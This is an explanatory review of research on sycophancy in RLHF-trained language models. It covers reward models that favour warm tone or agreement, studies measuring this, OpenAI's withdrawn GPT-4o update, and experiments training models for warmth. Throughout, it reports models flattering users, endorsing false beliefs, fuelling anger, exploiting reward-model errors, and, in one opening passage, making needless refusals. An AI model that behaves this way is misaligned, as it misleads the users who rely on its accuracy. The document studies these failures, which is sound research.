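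Descriptions of over-optimised chatbots are no clearer about emotion. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from an online course, lists typical signs of over-optimisation in early chat models, including stock openings such as "Certainly!", repetition, hedging, excessive apologies and needless refusals. Apologies and eager openings fit the suspicion that reward models overvalue emotional text, but hedging is the opposite of being opinionated. The list is informal and doesn't count how often each sign occurred. OpenAI's withdrawn 2025 update to GPT-4o is a better-known example, though the complaint was mainly about flattery.

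### Measuring tone as optimisation proceeds

The curves from Gao and colleagues and from Aouad and colleagues show scores, and the summarisation study measures human preference, but none of them shows how emotional or opinionated the answers become. An experiment to measure this would start with rewritten pairs, using the same pairs to estimate the reward model's bonus for each property and the bonus that people's choices support. This would give two values of w for each property, and the formula would convert each value into a predicted share of answers with that property at every value of β.

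Researchers would then train policies at several values of β and have people label the tone of the policies' answers at regular intervals, without seeing the reward scores. If the share of emotional answers matches what the reward model's bonus predicts and exceeds what people's bonus predicts, the policy is exploiting an error about tone. If the share rises just as much when the policy is trained with a reward model that lacks the bonus, the rise has another cause, perhaps that answers are getting longer and longer answers happen to be warmer. The prompts should include some where warmth is welcome and some where it is out of place, and the two groups should be analysed separately because an average over both could hide opposite errors.

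A version of this experiment without training would take less compute. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to imitate a trained policy. Someone could label a sample of such answers for emotion, opinion and criticism, apply the same weights, and plot each share against β. This method can't move more than about 9 nats (the logarithm of 8,192) from the starting model, because it only reweights answers that model has already written. It would never produce "pls halp", but it would show whether ordinary amounts of optimisation favour emotional answers.

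## How does a preference for tone differ from sycophancy?

Suppose a user writes, "I think you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon." The claim is false. An assistant can agree or disagree with it, in a warm or a flat tone. These four answers and their scores are invented:

| | Agrees | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Yes, and isn't that a wonderful thought!" (1.3) | "It's a wonderful thought, but sadly the wall is far too narrow!" (1.5) |
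| Flat | "Yes, you can." (0.7) | "No, the wall is too narrow." (1.1) |

Tone and opinion are properties of the answer alone, while agreement is a relation between the answer and the user's belief.

In this example, warmth adds 0.6 to the score of the agreeing answer and 0.4 to that of the correction. Agreement lowers the score by 0.2 in a warm tone and 0.4 in a flat one. The reward model therefore favours the correction when both answers have the same tone, but it scores the warm agreeing answer 0.2 higher than the flat correction. A researcher who compared only those two answers would wrongly conclude that the reward model favours agreement with false claims. The flattery test by Bharadwaj and colleagues has this weakness because its rewrites add praise and agreement together.

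The table still mixes agreement with truth, since the agreeing answers are also the false ones. To separate these, a researcher can keep the two flat answers and change the user's belief. If t is the reward for a true answer and a is the bonus for agreement, the gap in score between the true and the false answer is

- t − a when the user believes the false claim
- t + a when the user believes the truth

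The agreement bonus, a, is half the difference between the two gaps. If the gaps are 0.4 and 1.0, then t is 0.7 and a is 0.3. A reward model with these gaps gives a bonus for agreement even though it scores the correction higher for both users. On a factual question, the user's belief should make little difference to which answer is better, so a should be close to zero.

### Praise and criticism

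Tone and agreement are hardest to separate when a user asks for feedback. Someone who shares a poem they wrote probably hopes it is good, so a reward model that penalises all criticism would appear sycophantic even if its scores didn't depend on what the user hopes. The two can be distinguished when the user says they dislike the poem, because a model that penalises all criticism would still favour praise, while one that rewards agreement would favour criticism.

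In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five AI assistants from 2023 to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to math problems. In their requests, they said they really liked or really disliked the text. The feedback was more positive when the user liked the text and more negative when the user disliked it. A general preference for positive wording can't explain the more negative feedback.

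Praise can be sycophantic without endorsing any claim, as when an assistant calls a routine question brilliant. To test for this kind of flattery, a researcher would keep the praise the same, vary the quality of the work, and check whether the reward model still favours praise when the work is bad. The "You're right" features in the older GPT-J reward model are ambiguous because the network could be rewarding a polite phrase or a concession to the user.

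### Agreement in preference data

To find out what people reward, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 properties, including truthfulness, empathy, politeness, optimism and agreement with the user. The value φ of a property is +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The researchers then fitted

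P(people prefer A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each weight α estimates the effect of one property when the others are equal. Empathy, friendliness, optimism and politeness have their own weights, so the weight on agreement should exclude most of the effect of tone.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of people's choices, though assertiveness sometimes ranked higher. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chance of winning. The effects were modest, with no single property changing that chance by more than about six percentage points, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.24. The result for agreement combines agreement with stated beliefs and agreement with implied ones, because the researchers couldn't reliably estimate them separately. This grouping may partly explain its high rank.

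The regression doesn't distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues addressed this by having a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They rated agreement on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. These are the results for three datasets, as percentages of comparisons:

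| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equal | Preferred answer agrees less | Wins for the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-harmless | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | 59 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | 59 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | 52 |

People often preferred agreement where it was appropriate. For valid factual claims, preferred answers were more likely to agree more with the user than to agree less, by about 14 percentage points in Arena and the helpful-harmless data and by 4 in Community Alignment. The datasets differ more on invalid claims about morality or relationships, where the margin was +23 points in Arena, +3 in the helpful-harmless data and −2 in Community Alignment. Arena's votes could therefore teach a reward model to endorse a user's mistaken moral judgement, while the other two datasets show little or no preference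 for such agreement.

Tone and agreement are more closely linked in advice about personal problems. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) studies social sycophancy, which it defines as excessively protecting users' desired self-image. It measures emotional validation, indirect language, indirect suggestions for action, and acceptance of the user's framing. An answer can validate someone's feelings ("That sounds exhausting") while rejecting their framing ("but your sister wasn't being selfish").

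Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers had more emotional validation and more indirect language, but did not differ significantly in indirect action or in acceptance of the user's framing. In these data, people favoured a gentler tone without clearly favouring agreement with the user's premises. A later version of the study covers four datasets, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences in it as small.

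Researchers disagree about whether the preference for validation counts as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a multi-turn test of sycophancy, objects that ELEPHANT's scorers count warmth towards sycophancy. It tested cold replies written to score as low as possible on validation, indirectness and framing. The replies passed both ELEPHANT and the new test's sycophancy check, but most failed the new test's check for appropriate validation. A developer who trained a model to lower its ELEPHANT scores could therefore get a colder assistant and mistake it for a more honest one.

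A separate part of ELEPHANT avoids this problem by presenting the same moral conflict from each side. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the 11 models Cheng and colleagues tested affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases. Warmth alone can't produce that result, because a model could sympathize equally with both users while telling only one of them that they were right.

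### When optimisation increases agreement

Sharma and colleagues also measured what happens to three kinds of sycophancy when developers optimise answers against a reward model:

- *Feedback sycophancy* is adjusting comments on a text to whether the user likes it.
- *Answer sycophancy* is changing the answer to a factual question to match the user's suggestion.
- *Mimicry sycophancy* is repeating a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet, without correcting it.

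In Claude 2, reinforcement learning increased mimicry and feedback sycophancy, while best-of-n selection from up to 32 answers reduced mimicry and answer sycophancy. In an older assistant with 52 billion parameters, reinforcement learning increased feedback and answer sycophancy and had no clear effect on mimicry.

Feedback sycophancy is the only kind the researchers report rising in both training runs. It is also the kind most similar to a preference for tone, but the measure compares how positive the feedback is for users who like a text and for users who dislike it. If the assistant had become more positive about everything, this difference wouldn't have grown.

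The researchers also added a request for honest, accurate answers to the start of the conversation before the reward model scored it. Answers selected using these scores were consistently less sycophantic. The reward model could therefore favour candour more strongly than it did by default, though an explicit request for accuracy also gives people a reason to prefer candour.

Another of their tests shows how easily a preference for other qualities can be mistaken for a preference for agreement. For each of 266 misconceptions, they compared a correction with a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception. The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. But the bare corrections gave no explanation, while the researchers had used another reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 samples. When the correction explained the mistake,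 it usually scored higher, though the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which optimisation should increase agreement with false beliefs. Take one prompt that contains such a belief. Let p be the starting model's share of agreeing answers, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over its agreeing and correcting answers. At the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the share of agreeing answers changes by

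p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

(Their β is the inverse of this one.) Agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if it is smaller. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so moderate optimisation has little effect on agreement.

When optimisation is weak, the direction depends on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average score. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores, which can reverse the direction. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time, using ten equally likely answers, and otherwise gives one standard correction. People choose nine of the agreeing answers over the correction 55% of the time, but they choose the tenth, which is absurd, only 5% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, nine agreeing answers score 0.20 above the correction and one scores 2.94 below it, for an average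 of −0.11. The share of agreeing answers then depends on β:

| β | Share of agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49.8% |
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 87% |

At a β of 10, the low average reward for agreement makes it slightly rarer. At lower values of β, the policy stops giving the absurd answer and gives the other nine more often because they score slightly higher. A reward model can therefore penalise agreement on average and still produce a more agreeable policy.

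Shapira and colleagues trace the average score gap to people's choices. If the reward model fits those choices exactly, the gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. That average depends on how strongly people prefer one answer as well as how often they prefer agreement. In the example, people prefer agreement in nine of the ten pairings, but they prefer correction so strongly in the tenth that the average is negative.

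They also conjecture that this bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception. The large margin for agreement with invalid moral claims on Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own questions, is consistent with this. But the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared differ in too many other ways to test it.

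Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement by adding a mistaken user suggestion to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection made sycophantic answers more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

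These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but not reliably. Part of the gap may also come from tone. The instructions for generating the answers specified whether to agree with the user but not how warm to be, and an endorsement may naturally sound warmer than a correction.

Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that penalises answers for agreeing with a false belief in the prompt but leaves any bonus for warm wording in place. The penalty subtracted from the reward is β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that value is negative. In the example with a β of 0.1, a penalty of 0.19 keeps the share of agreeing answers at 50%. The researchers haven't tested this version, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement. A detector that mistook warmth for agreement would penalise kind corrections.

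Developers can also accidentally link tone to agreement when they write instructions for a judge model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values they had chosen as likely to reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". For each value, they trained two small Llama policies, one with a rubric that emphasised the value and one with a rubric that favoured its opposite.

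After 1,000 training steps, the policies agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests under the emphasised rubrics and 36.9% under the opposite ones. This gap of 3.0 percentage points was up from 0.3 at step 10. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6.0 points. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions. Rewarding supportiveness can therefore increase agreement when the rubric defines support as validating the user's views, but a rubric that defined it as kind wording might have a different effect.

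### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, object that researchers have blamed preference training without checking the earlier stages. One of these is supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate example answers. They tested three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. These are the sycophancy scores, in percent, before and after preference training:

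| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when challenged | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Social sycophancy (from ELEPHANT) | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that these models would be sycophantic without preference training. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because all three families used methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

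Supervised fine-tuning may also pass on the effects of earlier preference training. Much of the example text in these datasets came from larger language models that had already gone through preference training, so some of the agreeable habits could have come from that training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence.

In the ELEPHANT results, emotional validation and indirectness rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in all three model families, while the base models already tended to accept the user's framing. The gentle tone and the agreement with the user's premises therefore seem to come largely from different stages of training.

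Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data most associated with sycophancy. They averaged the difference in internal activity between answers that sided with a user and answers that didn't, then used this direction to score training texts. Supervised and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three model families, but models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many supervised examples. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", and the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. The direction may therefore partly detect cheerful wording as well as sycophancy, which would affect how the datasets rank.

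### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began a full rollback three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A tendency to match the user's feelings or a bonus for emotional intensity could explain why the model fuelled anger, but a bonus for cheerful wording would not.

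OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this signal and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the primary reward signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first announcement, as copied to its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

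An invented example shows how a new signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal lowers the score of a sycophantic answer by 0.4 and the thumbs signal raises it by 0.6. If the thumbs signal has a share u of the total weight, the net effect is

−0.4(1 − u) + 0.6u = u − 0.4

Below a share of 40%, training discourages sycophancy. Above it, training encourages sycophancy, although neither signal has changed.

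OpenAI missed the problem in testing partly because none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. Those users' quick ratings therefore differed from the company's later, considered judgement.

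OpenAI did not say what the primary signal was or publish an experiment that removed one change at a time. It also reported no analysis of features inside a reward model and no comparison of warm and flat answers with the same content. Its account supports the idea that thumbs ratings contributed to sycophancy, but doesn't show whether they rewarded agreement, praise, emotional language or a mixture.

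### What happens when developers train for warmth

Even if a reward model gives no bonus for agreement, a bonus for warmth could increase sycophancy if warmth and agreement tend to change together in a policy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether the two change together. They took 3,667 message pairs from real chatbot conversations, rewrote the chatbot's answers to be warmer while keeping the same content, and fine-tuned five language models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the results.

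To check that the training worked, the researchers used GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how probable a text is after "The friend said" and after "The stranger said". All five models became warmer by this measure. They then compared the warm and original models on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four tests, by 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points. The average increase was 7.4 points, below the range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. In a further set of tests, the researchers added personal statements or false beliefs to the questions:

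| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 6.8 |
| Question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

The warm models were 6.8 points worse on plain questions, so only about four of the 11 points for false beliefs reflect a greater tendency to agree with the user. The gap widened by a similar amount when users expressed sadness, even if they stated no false belief. Much of the lost accuracy was therefore not due to sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's project page for the study, gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one called coughing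 "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters rather than 877, but errors were still 7.0 points higher after controlling for length. Asking two of the models to be warm, without retraining them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

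The most informative control used the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style. Two models fine-tuned on these answers had error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. Fine-tuning on these conversations is therefore unlikely to cause the same damage regardless of the answers' style. But the cold rewrites also made the answers direct and concise, which could improve accuracy and hide any harm from the fine-tuning itself. Comparing these models with ones trained on the unaltered answers would address that.

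The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). The study shows that training a policy to be warm can make it more agreeable and less accurate. The policies learned by imitating rewritten answers, and no reward model scored them, so the study doesn't show that a reward model causes this. In RLHF, the reward model would also score the content of each warm answer, so a strong enough penalty for false statements could prevent the loss of accuracy.

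*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) challenges the result. Its researchers added controls trained on the same data and concluded that much of the damage in their fine-tuning experiments came from a change in the kind of data, not from the warm rewriting. The effects of warmth varied with the task, the model and the training method. Training for warmth improved empathy more consistently, but adapting the tone to each task did more to improve honesty and reduce sycophancy.

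The same researchers also tried reinforcement learning centred on empathy, which is closer to RLHF than imitating rewritten answers is. The policy became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty about beliefs got worse. Rewarding warmth may therefore make a model less accurate and less honest, but because the researchers chose empathy as the goal, the experiment doesn't show how strongly reward models trained on human choices reward warmth.
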